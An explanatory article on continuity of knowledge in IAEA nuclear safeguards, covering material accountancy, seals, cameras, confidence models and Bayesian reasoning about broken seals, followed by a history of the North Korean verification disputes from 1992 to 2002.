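# Loss and restoration of continuity of knowledge in safeguards monitoring

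## What continuity of knowledge is and what a broken seal proves

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken, trustworthy record that nobody has moved, altered or replaced an item since inspectors last verified it. The term is used in nuclear safeguards, the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept these checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

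IAEA inspectors cannot watch every drum of uranium all year. They count and measure the material on visits months apart, and rely on seals, cameras and radiation sensors in between. A state that wanted to take material would do it between visits, so an inspection in March is of little use by September unless the material was monitored over the summer. Blair, Baldwin and colleagues (2012), in *A New Look at Continuity of Knowledge*, call continuity of knowledge one of the agency's long-standing fundamental measures, and expect the agency to rely on it more as the nuclear industry grows.

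A gap in the monitoring record can open when a seal breaks, a camera loses power, or a government sends the inspectors away. How much inspectors can still conclude depends mostly on what they verified before the gap and what they can measure after it.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the working vocabulary but has no legal force of its own; the binding terms are in each state's safeguards agreement. The agency considers absolute assurance impossible, even for a year in which every seal holds. It aims for credible assurance and some deterrence from the risk of early detection.

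### How accountancy sets a baseline

Safeguards begin with nuclear material accountancy, which means measuring and recording nuclear material so that inspectors can compare what is present with what the state declared. A plant's operator divides it into material balance areas, with boundaries chosen so that the operator can measure what crosses them and take stock of what is inside. The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, counting and measuring everything on hand. Between inventories, the operator records every receipt, shipment and loss. The state reports the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors check them with their own measurements.

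Closing the books at the end of a period takes one line of arithmetic:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The book inventory, PB + X − Y, is the amount that should be there. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the book inventory minus PE. If a store opens the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, its book inventory is 550 kg, and a count of 547 kg leaves a MUF of 3 kg.

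Whether those 3 kg matter depends on the plant. In a store of fuel assemblies, where every item stays whole, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other figure, though the cause may be only a clerical mistake. A plant that dissolves, blends or enriches its material will nearly always show some difference, because instruments err and residue stays behind in pipes and filters. When such a plant closes its books, the IAEA expects a relative uncertainty of between 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. For a reprocessing plant that handled 800 kg of plutonium in the period, 1% is 8 kg, which is also the amount of plutonium at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. Accountancy alone is therefore imprecise at a large bulk plant, even in a year without any gap in monitoring.

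An inventory that inspectors have verified becomes the baseline for whatever they find later.

### How seals and cameras carry the baseline forward

Containment and surveillance cover the time until the next inventory. Containment means the structures, such as walls, lids and casks, that keep anyone from reaching or moving the material undetected. Surveillance means observation by an inspector or a recording device. A seal shows afterwards that someone has opened what it closed, but does not stop them from opening it.

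Even for that purpose a seal is not enough by itself. The IAEA describes a sealing system as consisting of the containment that encloses the material, the means of applying the seal, and the seal itself. Inspectors must examine all three before they can say that the system worked. For example, somebody could cut through the bottom of a drum and weld it shut again without disturbing the seal on the lid. The underside of a spent fuel cask is hard to inspect because the cask has to be lifted. Inspectors can instead run a seal between the cask and an immovable object, and as long as that seal holds they know that nobody has lifted the cask.

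The agency uses passive and active seals. A passive seal has no electronics and carries a unique number and markings. Inspectors learn that someone has opened it only when they next look at it or send it to headquarters. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, often a fibre-optic cable, and records every opening and closing in a cryptographically protected log. Inspectors can check some active seals remotely.

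Continuity of knowledge mainly saves inspectors from repeating work. Some power reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings. If the core has stayed under seal since the last inventory, inspectors can skip the fuel inside it during the yearly verification and measure it when the operator next opens the reactor. For material that is hard to verify, the IAEA normally applies two containment and surveillance measures together, such as a seal and a camera, to increase confidence in the result and reduce the need to measure again.

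Seals also break for ordinary reasons, such as a worker catching one with a trolley or firefighters having to get through a door. The agency expects to be told of any such break by the fastest means available. Under its rules, an anomaly in containment or surveillance does not necessarily indicate that material is missing. A broken seal proves only that the containment may have been open at some time since the last check, and inspectors ultimately determine whether material is missing by verifying the material itself.

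### The amounts and times that matter

The IAEA uses two measures to judge how serious a possible loss would be. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility of making one bomb. It differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, because it allows for unavoidable losses in manufacture. Conversion time is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency defines high-enriched uranium as uranium with 20% or more of the isotope uranium-235.

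| Material at the start | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| High-enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated plutonium compounds, mixtures or scrap | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Unirradiated high-enriched uranium compounds, mixtures or scrap | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months |
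| Uranium enriched below 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t natural, 20 t depleted) | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 t | 3–12 months |

These times rest on pessimistic assumptions about the state. The IAEA assumes that every necessary plant already exists, that the state has tested its processes with substitute materials, and that it has finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The times exclude transport and final assembly. A state that had made none of these preparations would need much longer.

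Conversion times help determine how soon inspectors must be able to notice a diversion. The agency calls this period the detection time and uses it to plan how often it checks. If a store of natural uranium goes three weeks without cameras, inspectors still have time to return and find a theft before anyone could have made a weapon from the material, but they may not if the store holds plutonium metal.

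Short gaps can matter too, because the agency plans against both abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. A short gap can hide an abrupt diversion. To detect protracted diversion, inspectors depend on the material accounts balancing over time, and a series of gaps that each look harmless weakens that check.

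### Three questions that a gap raises

Suppose inspectors return to a plutonium store of 100 canisters, each holding 2 kg, after a year without seals or cameras. They want to know what was in the store when the record stopped, what people did with the plutonium during that year, and what is in the store now. Different evidence helps answer each question, and much confusion about monitoring gaps comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all three.

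Inspectors need a baseline to establish how much material was present when the gap began. If they had verified the 200 kg shortly before, they can look the figure up, but if they had never finished verifying it, no later count can show how much there should be.

For the present contents, inspectors have to re-verify, i.e. count and measure again to set a new baseline. This takes more effort than it may seem. The IAEA uses a sampling formula to decide how many items in a group to measure:

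n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β the risk inspectors will accept of missing a diversion, and D the smallest number of items a thief must empty to get the amount in question. A thief must empty four 2 kg canisters to collect 8 kg. With N = 100, D = 4 and β = 0.05, the formula gives 53 canisters. For an even chance of detection, it gives 16. The formula also assumes that an emptied canister is easy to recognise. A thief could instead take 80 g from each of the 100 canisters, which also makes 8 kg, and leave each one 96% full. Neither a count nor a crude measurement would reveal that. The agency therefore distinguishes between gross defects (nearly everything missing), partial defects (some fraction missing) and bias defects (only a little missing), and each type needs better instruments than the one before.

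If the inspectors do all this perfectly and find 200 kg, they know what is there today but not yet what people did with the material during the gap. One concealment method the IAEA lists is borrowing, in which a state brings in material from another site to cover a shortage during the inspection. Exact measurement in one store will not detect borrowing unless inspectors also check the other sites. If they instead find 192 kg, they know that 8 kg is missing, but the measurement does not show when it left or where it is.

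The agency's own example of misuse is an operator who puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to breed plutonium, and takes them out again. If this happens during a gap in monitoring, every declared fuel assembly will be in its place afterwards, so an item count will not reveal a problem, even though there is new plutonium that no inspector has seen. An instrument that tracks the reactor's power through the flow and temperature of its coolant can reveal such irradiation, but only if it is running at the time.

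Past activity also leaves other traces. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and analyse single particles for signs of past work, and they can compare the operator's logs with what they find. Such evidence can expose a false account of the gap, and sometimes it does much more. But it differs from re-measurement and has its own weaknesses, because the operator writes the logs and a swipe can only pick up what the activity left behind.

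### A model of decaying confidence

Re-verification is expensive, so inspectors need a way to decide when a damaged record is still good enough. Robert Bean, Dianna Blair and Chris Pickett proposed one in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions with Confidence*, published in 2014 in the bulletin of ESARDA, an association for safeguards research.

They start with a single method, such as one seal, and ask how confident an inspector can be, from 0 to 100%, that this method has preserved continuity of knowledge. The answer depends on how good the initial knowledge was, how much time has passed, how often the method samples the item, how often the equipment fails, and what an adversary may have done. If these factors are independent of one another, they multiply:

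C(method) = C(initial knowledge) × C(time) × C(sampling rate) × C(failure rate) × C(adversary actions) × …

The seal scores about 0.95, with 0.99 for initial knowledge, 0.98 for time, 0.98 for adversary actions and 1 for the rest. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero, which seems plainly right. If nobody ever measured a container, there is no knowledge for even a flawless camera to preserve.

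For several methods together, Bean, Blair and Pickett take a weighted average, where each weight w stands for the quality or effectiveness of the method:

C(overall) = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a store has a seal with confidence 0.95 and weight 0.6, and a camera with weight 0.4 that failed some time ago and so scores 0. The overall confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57. Under the IAEA's rule for dual systems, which the three researchers quote from an earlier edition of the glossary, the result is acceptable only if both devices worked as specified, their data confirm the operator's declarations, and nobody finds evidence of tampering. The researchers read this to mean that confidence falls to zero as soon as either device fails. They acknowledge that their proposal departs from this practice. It would spare the agency an all-or-nothing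 verdict and some costly re-verification.

Inspectors' confidence in what they know about an item is highest just after they measure it. It then falls as they become less sure that nobody has moved the item and that no sensor has failed unnoticed. Each check raises it again, and a device failure lowers it suddenly. Below some threshold, inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier knowledge, and only a full re-verification restores continuity. How fast confidence falls depends on the device. Bean, Blair and Pickett reproduce an earlier calculation in which the chance that a passive seal reveals tampering rises and falls markedly between visits, while the chance for an active seal, which checks itself far more often, stays near its maximum.

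The paper bases the time between inspections on a rule from sound recording, where an engineer must sample a signal at twice its highest frequency or lose information. If diverting one significant quantity of uranium-235 from fresh low-enriched fuel and enriching it in secret would take twelve months, a check every six months is enough. The analogy is loose because a diversion is not a periodic signal, but the rule makes sense because an inspector who comes every six months finds the loss with at least half of the twelve months left. The six-month interval depends on the twelve-month estimate, which is the top of the IAEA's range for such uranium. At the bottom of the range, three months, the same reasoning calls for a check every six weeks.

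The threshold matters most where nobody can re-verify the material. Once the operator of a geological repository fills the tunnels, inspectors can no longer measure the spent fuel or reach the seals on its containers. They would have to rely on watching the entrance and using seismic sensors to detect undeclared digging. If a record were lost, they could not replace it with a new count without digging up the fuel.

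Bean, Blair and Pickett call the model's averaging step a significant simplification, because methods may share a cause of failure. If a camera and an electronic seal each fail one year in ten, independently, both fail in the same year one year in a hundred. If the failures instead come from a shared power supply, both fail one year in ten. The factors the model multiplies are not really independent either. Equipment has more chances to fail the longer it runs, so a model with separate terms for time and failure rate may count the same risk twice.

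Averaging can also lower overall confidence when a working device is added. A seal alone has a confidence of 0.95, but adding a camera with confidence 0.5 and weight 0.4 reduces the figure to 0.77, even though the camera provides more evidence. If the two devices are independent chances to catch an intruder, the intruder evades both with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the pair catches the intruder 97.5% of the time. Under this rule, a seal with a dead camera scores 0.95, the same as the seal alone. A seal with a dead camera can therefore score 0, 0.57 or 0.95, depending on the rule.

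The right figure depends on why the camera failed. A value of 0.95 is fair if lightning struck only the camera, but far too high if somebody cut the power to work on the seal unseen, in which case the IAEA's zero looks sensible. No formula based only on the state of the devices can distinguish these cases, and the agency's strict rule at least errs on the safe side. The model also does not specify a threshold. At 0.5 the store in the example would pass, and at 0.7 the inspectors would have to measure everything again.

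A confidence of 0.57 that the record is unbroken does not mean a 43% chance that someone stole plutonium. Estimating the chance of theft requires knowing how often records break when nobody is stealing anything.

### How far a broken seal should raise suspicion

Bean, Blair and Pickett leave open a question of this kind: if a seal appears broken but a camera in the same room shows nothing unusual, how should the inspectors' confidence change? Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, gives a rough answer. The figures below are invented for illustration.

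Suppose that thieves break into 100 of 10,000 sealed stores (1%) during the year to take material. They leave a broken seal nine times out of ten and otherwise get around it without a trace, so 90 of these stores show a broken seal. In the other 9,900 stores, seals break only by accident.

At sites where accidents are common, for example because forklifts often hit the containers, 10% of the stores with no theft, or 990, also have a broken seal. In total, 1,080 stores have a broken seal, 90 of which had a theft, so finding one raises the probability of theft from 1% to about 8%. That justifies measuring the material but hardly justifies accusing anyone.

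If accidents break only one seal in a thousand, about ten stores without a theft have a broken seal, and thefts account for 90 of the roughly 100 broken seals. A broken seal then raises the probability of theft from 1% to 90%.

The results also depend on the assumed starting probability of theft. If theft occurs in one store in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the two results fall to about 1% and 47%. People who begin with different suspicions of a state will therefore interpret the same broken seal differently, even if they all reason well. They will agree much more readily about an intact seal. With the original figures, an intact seal lowers the probability of theft from 1% to about 0.1% whether accidents are common or rare, because an accident rate of 10% only slightly reduces the number of intact seals on stores where no theft occurred.

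Suppose a camera that misses one theft in ten shows no sign of one. In the case where accidents are rare, 9 thefts remain against about 10 innocent stores, and the probability of theft drops from 90% to 48%. The inspectors then measure 53 canisters, a sample that misses one theft in twenty, and find all of them full. The probability falls to about 4%. If the camera had been dead all year, the broken seal and the clean sample together would have left the probability at 31%, and most inspectors would presumably go on to open the remaining 47 canisters.

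Measurement can gradually reduce doubt about an anomaly, but only about whether material is missing now. A thief who removed plutonium and returned it, or borrowed some from elsewhere for the measurement, would pass every time. The calculation also treats each piece of evidence as independent. That assumption is weak, because someone skilled enough to deceive the camera may well be skilled enough to prepare the canisters.

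A state can also influence how often seals appear to break by accident. If it planned to take material, it could benefit from first making broken seals ordinary, through several years of careless handling or petty tampering, so that the break that mattered drew no attention. The agency therefore has good reason to investigate breaks that almost certainly mean nothing. Estimating the odds of an accident is pointless when the state openly cuts the seals itself, as North Korea did at its Yongbyon nuclear site in 2002. Even then, the cut seals do not show what happened to the material.

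### What the IAEA can conclude

The IAEA sends the state a statement of results after each inspection, usually within 60 days. Once it has verified an inventory, it also sends a statement of its conclusions for each material balance area, including the MUF. Once a year it draws a conclusion for the state as a whole, which the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees the agency.

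The favourable conclusion rests on a finding that there is no indication of diversion. Its strongest form, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. The agency draws it only for states that have also accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It must also have found no indication that declared material has been diverted, that declared plants have made anything undeclared, or that undeclared material or activities exist anywhere in the state. A finding of "no indication" is only as reliable as the inspectors' means of detecting a problem. A camera that records nothing also produces no indications, so after a gap in monitoring the finding means little until inspectors have measured the material again.

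The agency may also be unable to reach a conclusion about a state. It counts anything that hinders its ability to do so as an anomaly, including the failure to attain a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason". A flood that destroys the cameras and a government that refuses inspectors entry can therefore lead to the same formal result. The agency is then neither accusing the state nor clearing it, and the uncertainty can last. Inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since June 2025.

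Non-compliance means that a state has violated its safeguards agreement. Missing material can put a state in non-compliance. An unresolved discrepancy in the records may lead the IAEA to determine that declared material is unaccountably missing. For states under comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA defines diversion to include removal "for purposes unknown", so it can find diversion without finding a weapon or a weapons programme. A state can also violate its agreement by refusing access that the agreement grants, even if no material is missing. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, the Board of Governors decides how to respond to a violation.

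## North Korea, 1992 to 1994: reactor fuel removed before its history could be measured

When IAEA inspectors began work in North Korea in May 1992, they had no baseline. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In the meantime it had started up a reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, and from 1986 to 1992 no inspector monitored what went into or came out of it. The reactor is usually called the 5-megawatt reactor after its electrical output, but it produces about 25 megawatts of heat. It runs on natural uranium, uses graphite to slow the neutrons, and resembles the Calder Hall reactors in which Britain made plutonium for weapons.

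### What North Korea declared and what the samples showed

A reactor produces plutonium inside its fuel. To use the plutonium in a weapon, a state must dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called separation or reprocessing. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams, too little for a bomb. It said it did this once, in the spring of 1990, at an unfinished plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, and that the plutonium came from a few damaged fuel rods. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, calculates that this amount corresponds to about 70 rods, out of the roughly 8,000 that the reactor holds.

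Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which operators handled the purified plutonium. They used the wipes to date the plutonium's separation. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago it took place. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

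The waste did not match the product either. In a reactor, neutrons turn uranium into plutonium-239 and, over time, turn some of that into plutonium-240. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore contain the same share of plutonium-240. The IAEA found different shares, which implied that the operators had processed other rods as well. It also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed.

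North Korea answered that waste from a small separation experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had not allowed for uneven irradiation in the reactor. North Korea supplied few operating records to support this. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought the North Korean account could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements. Old waste in a tank could hardly explain smears of freshly purified plutonium in a different part of the process.

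The samples did not reliably indicate how much plutonium had been separated, because three campaigns that each yielded a few grams could leave the same kinds of traces as three that yielded kilograms. IAEA inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel than it declared from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would add a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken many more rods out of the 5-megawatt reactor, which could add several kilograms. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that agency officials told North Korea in January 1993 that they could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms".

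### The request for a special inspection

The more fuel an operator dissolves, the more radioactive waste is left over, so a tank of undeclared waste might have revealed how much fuel North Korea had dissolved. American satellite photographs showed two places near the Radiochemical Laboratory that looked like camouflaged waste sites. At one, a structure resembling the waste stores of other Soviet-supplied research reactors had been covered with earth and landscaping. The other was a building 50 metres long. Early photographs showed two storeys and trenches running towards the laboratory, while later ones showed a single storey, with soil banked up around the lower floor. Inspectors visited the building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and saw only one storey and that it was under military control.

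The IAEA asked to go back, enter the space below the floor and take samples. North Korea refused on the grounds that both sites were military and that the agency was relying on intelligence from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows the agency to use to seek further information and access to more places when what the state has provided is not adequate. The Board of Governors declared the access "essential and urgent" on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the notice ran out.

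North Korea then claimed a "unique status", neither inside the treaty nor outside it. In a memorandum to the UN Security Council (1994), it said it would still accept inspections only to verify that no diversion had occurred since February 1993. In effect, it agreed to let the agency maintain continuity of knowledge from that date, but not investigate the years in dispute.

### The unloading

The fuel still in the reactor was now the best evidence of those years. North Korea maintained that virtually all of it was the original load from 1986. If so, the country could not have separated kilograms of plutonium at the Radiochemical Laboratory. The IAEA considered it vital to find out whether the fuel was the first core, according to its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

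In April 1994 North Korea shut the reactor down to refuel it. The agency asked to watch the unloading and to set aside a few hundred rods from specific places in the core for later measurement. On 12 May North Korea reported that it had already begun unloading without these arrangements. It later let inspectors observe the remaining work but refused to let them select rods.

The unloading also went much faster than expected. North Korea had told the agency that it would take two months, and several American and IAEA officials thought it would take much longer. But North Korea brought in a new unloading machine and, according to one IAEA official, worked around the clock. By 27 May it had emptied almost half the core. Blix warned the Security Council that day that, at that rate, the IAEA would lose the chance to select rods within days. Three days later the Council urged North Korea to proceed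 only in a way that kept the measurements possible. North Korea continued, and on 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed. Blix wrote that the agency's ability to determine past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

According to a British minister's answer in Parliament, Blix also told the Council on 3 June that no technical or safety reason had required North Korea to start removing the fuel in May, and that it could have paused at any time. On 10 June the Board suspended technical aid to North Korea. North Korea then left the IAEA but let inspectors continue to watch the fuel.

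### Why the position of a rod mattered

Burn-up is the energy released per tonne of fuel, measured in megawatt-days. It increases with a rod's time in the reactor and with the density of neutrons around it. Neutrons are densest in the middle of the core, where rods reach several times the burn-up of rods near the edge. Inspectors can therefore learn little from a rod's burn-up about how long it was in the reactor unless they know its position in the core.

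Suppose, with invented figures, that after eight years a first core has a burn-up of 900 in the centre and 300 at the edge. A replacement rod loaded into the centre in 1989 would have been there for about five of those years and would reach about 560. An original rod from somewhere between the centre and the edge would also reach 560. Once both are in a storage pond, inspectors cannot tell them apart by burn-up alone. If they know that a rod came from the centre, a reading of 560 instead of the expected 900 indicates that it is a replacement.

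Rods from a partial replacement would have had much less burn-up than their neighbours. If North Korea had replaced the whole core at once, the pattern might have looked regular, and inspectors would have had to judge whether the burn-up was too low for a reactor that had run since 1986. Burn-up alone would then have been weaker evidence, because it also depends on how well the reactor ran.

The average burn-up was not enough to determine whether the fuel had been in the reactor since 1986 or 1989. Albright's central estimate for the fuel unloaded in 1994 is 600 megawatt-days per tonne. If the fuel dated from 1986, the reactor must have run at full power about 40% of the time. If it dated from 1989, the figure is about 65%. Both figures are believable, since American officials thought the reactor had run poorly in its first years and better later.

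North Korea claimed that its method preserved the necessary information. It made its case in two telexes, which the IAEA circulated in *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994* (1994). The reactor has 812 vertical fuel channels, each holding a stack of up to ten rods. The operators put the 40 rods from four channels into each basket and recorded the channel numbers, the order of the rods and each basket's place in the pond. Inspectors confirmed the records every day, North Korea said, so the agency could reconstruct the positions later. It also complained that the agency had changed its mind. In February 1993 North Korea had offered to let inspectors check the rods at the next refuelling, and the agency had replied that this would not resolve the inconsistencies.

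Blix answered that later measurements "would have no practical value", because they would rest on operators' records that nobody could verify, and because nobody could reconstruct the arrangement of the core. If the records were honest, they would have contained a good deal of information, since they placed each rod within a group of four channels out of 812. But the operator that wrote them was the same one that might have replaced the core in 1989. If it knew each rod's approximate burn-up, it could have recorded false positions that made the fuel look like a first core. Inspectors could have ruled this out by choosing and sealing a few hundred rods themselves.

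After the unloading, inspectors could still count every rod in the pond, seal the rods and detect any later removal. Of the three questions that a gap raises, they could answer the one about present contents, at least for the number of rods. The amount of plutonium in the rods was less certain because it depends on burn-up, which nobody had measured. Albright estimated it at 25 kg, plus or minus 8 kg. Counting the rods also could not show whether they were the first or second set of 8,000 rods to come out of the reactor.

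### How analysts estimated the missing plutonium

The published estimates start from a reactor shutdown in 1989. US Secretary of Defense Les Aspin said in 1993 that it had lasted 100 days, but an American official later put it closer to 70. Albright compared the reactor with the British ones at Calder Hall and concluded that 70 days might have been enough to unload only half the core. But in 1994 North Korea used two unloading machines to empty almost the whole core in under a month, and nobody outside the country knew how many machines it had in 1989. Albright therefore assumed that between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel had come out.

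To get from fuel to plutonium, he used the IAEA's samples. Their plutonium-240 content, 2.25 to 2.5%, corresponds to a burn-up of about 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne. A reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so each tonne held 0.27 to 0.30 kg. Taking the middle of that range:

25 t × 0.285 kg/t ≈ 7 kg

50 t × 0.285 kg/t ≈ 14 kg

Some plutonium always ends up in the waste, and Albright put the amount that North Korea may have separated at 6 to 13 kg.

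Other estimates were similar or higher. In *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, the environmental group NRDC attributes estimates of 6 to 8 kg to the US State Department and 8 to 9 kg to the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Summary of North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal*, by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts estimated as much as 24 kg. A significant quantity is 8 kg, so these figures range from 0.75 to 3 significant quantities.

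All of these estimates assume that North Korea removed a large amount of fuel in 1989. The shutdown gave it the opportunity, and the samples make undeclared separation very likely, but neither shows how much fuel was removed. Albright warned that the estimates might be high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated. The upper end of his own range also assumes that the samples represent the whole core. If the operators had unloaded only the half with the highest burn-up, the average burn-up for the full core would have been nearer 200. The core would then have contained about 10 kg of plutonium, and the removed half would have held 7 kg of it.

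### Reading the reactor's graphite

A reactor's graphite blocks normally stay in place when operators change its fuel, so they are exposed to neutrons from every core the reactor has held, including any removed in secret. The graphite isotope ratio method uses this exposure to estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made in its lifetime.

Graphite contains traces of boron. Natural boron has about four atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and disappears, while boron-11 hardly reacts, so the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 rises as the reactor runs. Neutrons also make plutonium in the fuel. Inspectors would take small graphite samples, measure the ratio and use a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it had made.

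de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, simulated the Yongbyon reactor and fitted a formula to the result, where R is the ratio of boron-11 to boron-10:

plutonium in kg = 31.96 × ln(R) − 44.97

For natural boron, the formula gives about zero. For R = 9.7, it gives about 27.6 kg of plutonium, the estimated amount the reactor had made by 1994 if no core had come out earlier. Another 8 kg would raise R to about 12.4, a difference far larger than the error of a laboratory measurement.

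In principle this could have made up for the lost positions. Inspectors would have needed only a random sample of rods to estimate the plutonium in the pond. If the graphite measurements had given a total of 36 kg and the rods had contained 28 kg, the other 8 kg would have been in fuel that left the reactor earlier.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt also calculated how an error in measuring the ratio affects the plutonium estimate. The errors below are for a lifetime total of 77 kg, their figure for 1986 to 2020.

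| Ratio measured in the graphite | Plutonium error if the ratio is off by 0.1% | If off by 1% | If off by 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron-11 to boron-10 | 0.06 kg | 0.6 kg | 0.9 kg |
| Dysprosium-163 to dysprosium-164 | 0.13 kg | 1.0 kg | 1.6 kg |
| Samarium-147 to samarium-148 | 0.8 kg | 5.6 kg | 11 kg |

With boron, even a fairly poor measurement leaves an error well below the 5 kg or so that a North Korean weapon may contain. But the table includes only the measurement error. The simulation treats the core as an endless array of identical channels. In the real reactor, the neutron density varies from place to place, and according to North Korea, one side of the core received fewer neutrons than the other in the early years. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt acknowledge that inspectors would need a model of the full core, and the errors in that model could well exceed those in the table.

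Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) completed a proof-of-principle experiment in 1994, the year of the unloading, and described it in *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements* (2001). They later tried the method on a British power reactor, and the *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* gives the figure they reached without knowing what the operator had declared. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt regard the trial as a success, but the case was favourable because the operator had nothing to hide. According to PNNL's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, the method does not require a detailed operating history, but having one reduces the uncertainty. North Korea has provided very little of its reactor's history.

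The method also requires access to the reactor before anyone dismantles it, with the original graphite still in place. If North Korea had replaced the blocks, the boron ratio would show only the production since then. The method does not show when the plutonium was made or where it is. According to the same simulation, the reactor has made roughly another 50 kg since 1994, and North Korea has reprocessed the fuel, including the rods it unloaded that year. To isolate a batch from 1989, inspectors would now have to subtract all the later production, each part of which has its own uncertainty of about 2 kg. The method would be more useful today for checking a declared lifetime total.

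### The Agreed Framework freeze

Former US president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang in June 1994 to calm the crisis. North Korea promised not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the unloaded rods while it negotiated with the United States. It let inspectors stay to check this and agreed to maintain the "continuity of safeguards", but it did not agree to let them determine whether it had diverted plutonium in the past.

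The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite reactors and related plants, and the United States agreed to arrange for light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons plutonium, with a total output of about 2,000 megawatts. To verify the freeze, IAEA inspectors used seals and cameras to monitor the 5-megawatt reactor, two larger reactors under construction, the Radiochemical Laboratory and the spent fuel in the pond. A frozen plant is easier to monitor than a working one because almost any activity in it is a breach.

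The freeze did not extend to the two suspected waste sites or to any plutonium that North Korea had already separated. North Korea was to return to full compliance only once a significant part of the light-water project was complete, but before the delivery of key nuclear components. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, recounts in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) that the agency expected a delay. The agency sent North Korea a technical paper on the information that had to be preserved so that inspectors could one day verify the 1992 declaration. Inspectors had still not verified the declaration when North Korea cut the seals in December 2002.

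## North Korea, 2002 to 2006: seals cut and inspectors expelled

The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, though North Korea denied making the admission. Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* records that the consortium supplying fuel oil under the Agreed Framework suspended its deliveries in November. On 12 December North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it would restart its frozen plants to generate electricity. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and said it would act alone if the agency was slow.

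### December 2002

Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, replied to the first letter the same day, according to his report to the Board of Governors, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (IAEA, 2002). He asked North Korea to leave the equipment alone because "the continuity of safeguards" depended on it, and warned that restarting the plants would greatly complicate the agency's work on the disputed 1992 declaration.

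North Korea replied on 14 December that the freeze came from its agreement with the United States and did not concern the IAEA. ElBaradei did not insist that the plants stay shut, since a state may run a reactor under safeguards. He offered to switch from monitoring a freeze to monitoring working plants, and asked for time to decide which seals and cameras could be removed. Had North Korea accepted, it could have restarted the reactor with the IAEA's monitoring record intact, but a week later its staff began cutting the seals.

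| Date | Place | What North Korea did | Material affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December | 5-megawatt reactor | Cut most seals and disabled the surveillance equipment | 20 damaged irradiated rods in dry storage |
| 22 December | Spent fuel pond | Cut all seals and disabled all cameras | About 8,000 irradiated rods |
| 23 December | Fuel fabrication plant | Cut seals on equipment and material | Large quantities of uranium scrap |
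| 23–24 December | Radiochemical Laboratory | Removed seals and disabled cameras | A little plutonium oxide powder, and less plutonium in waste tanks |

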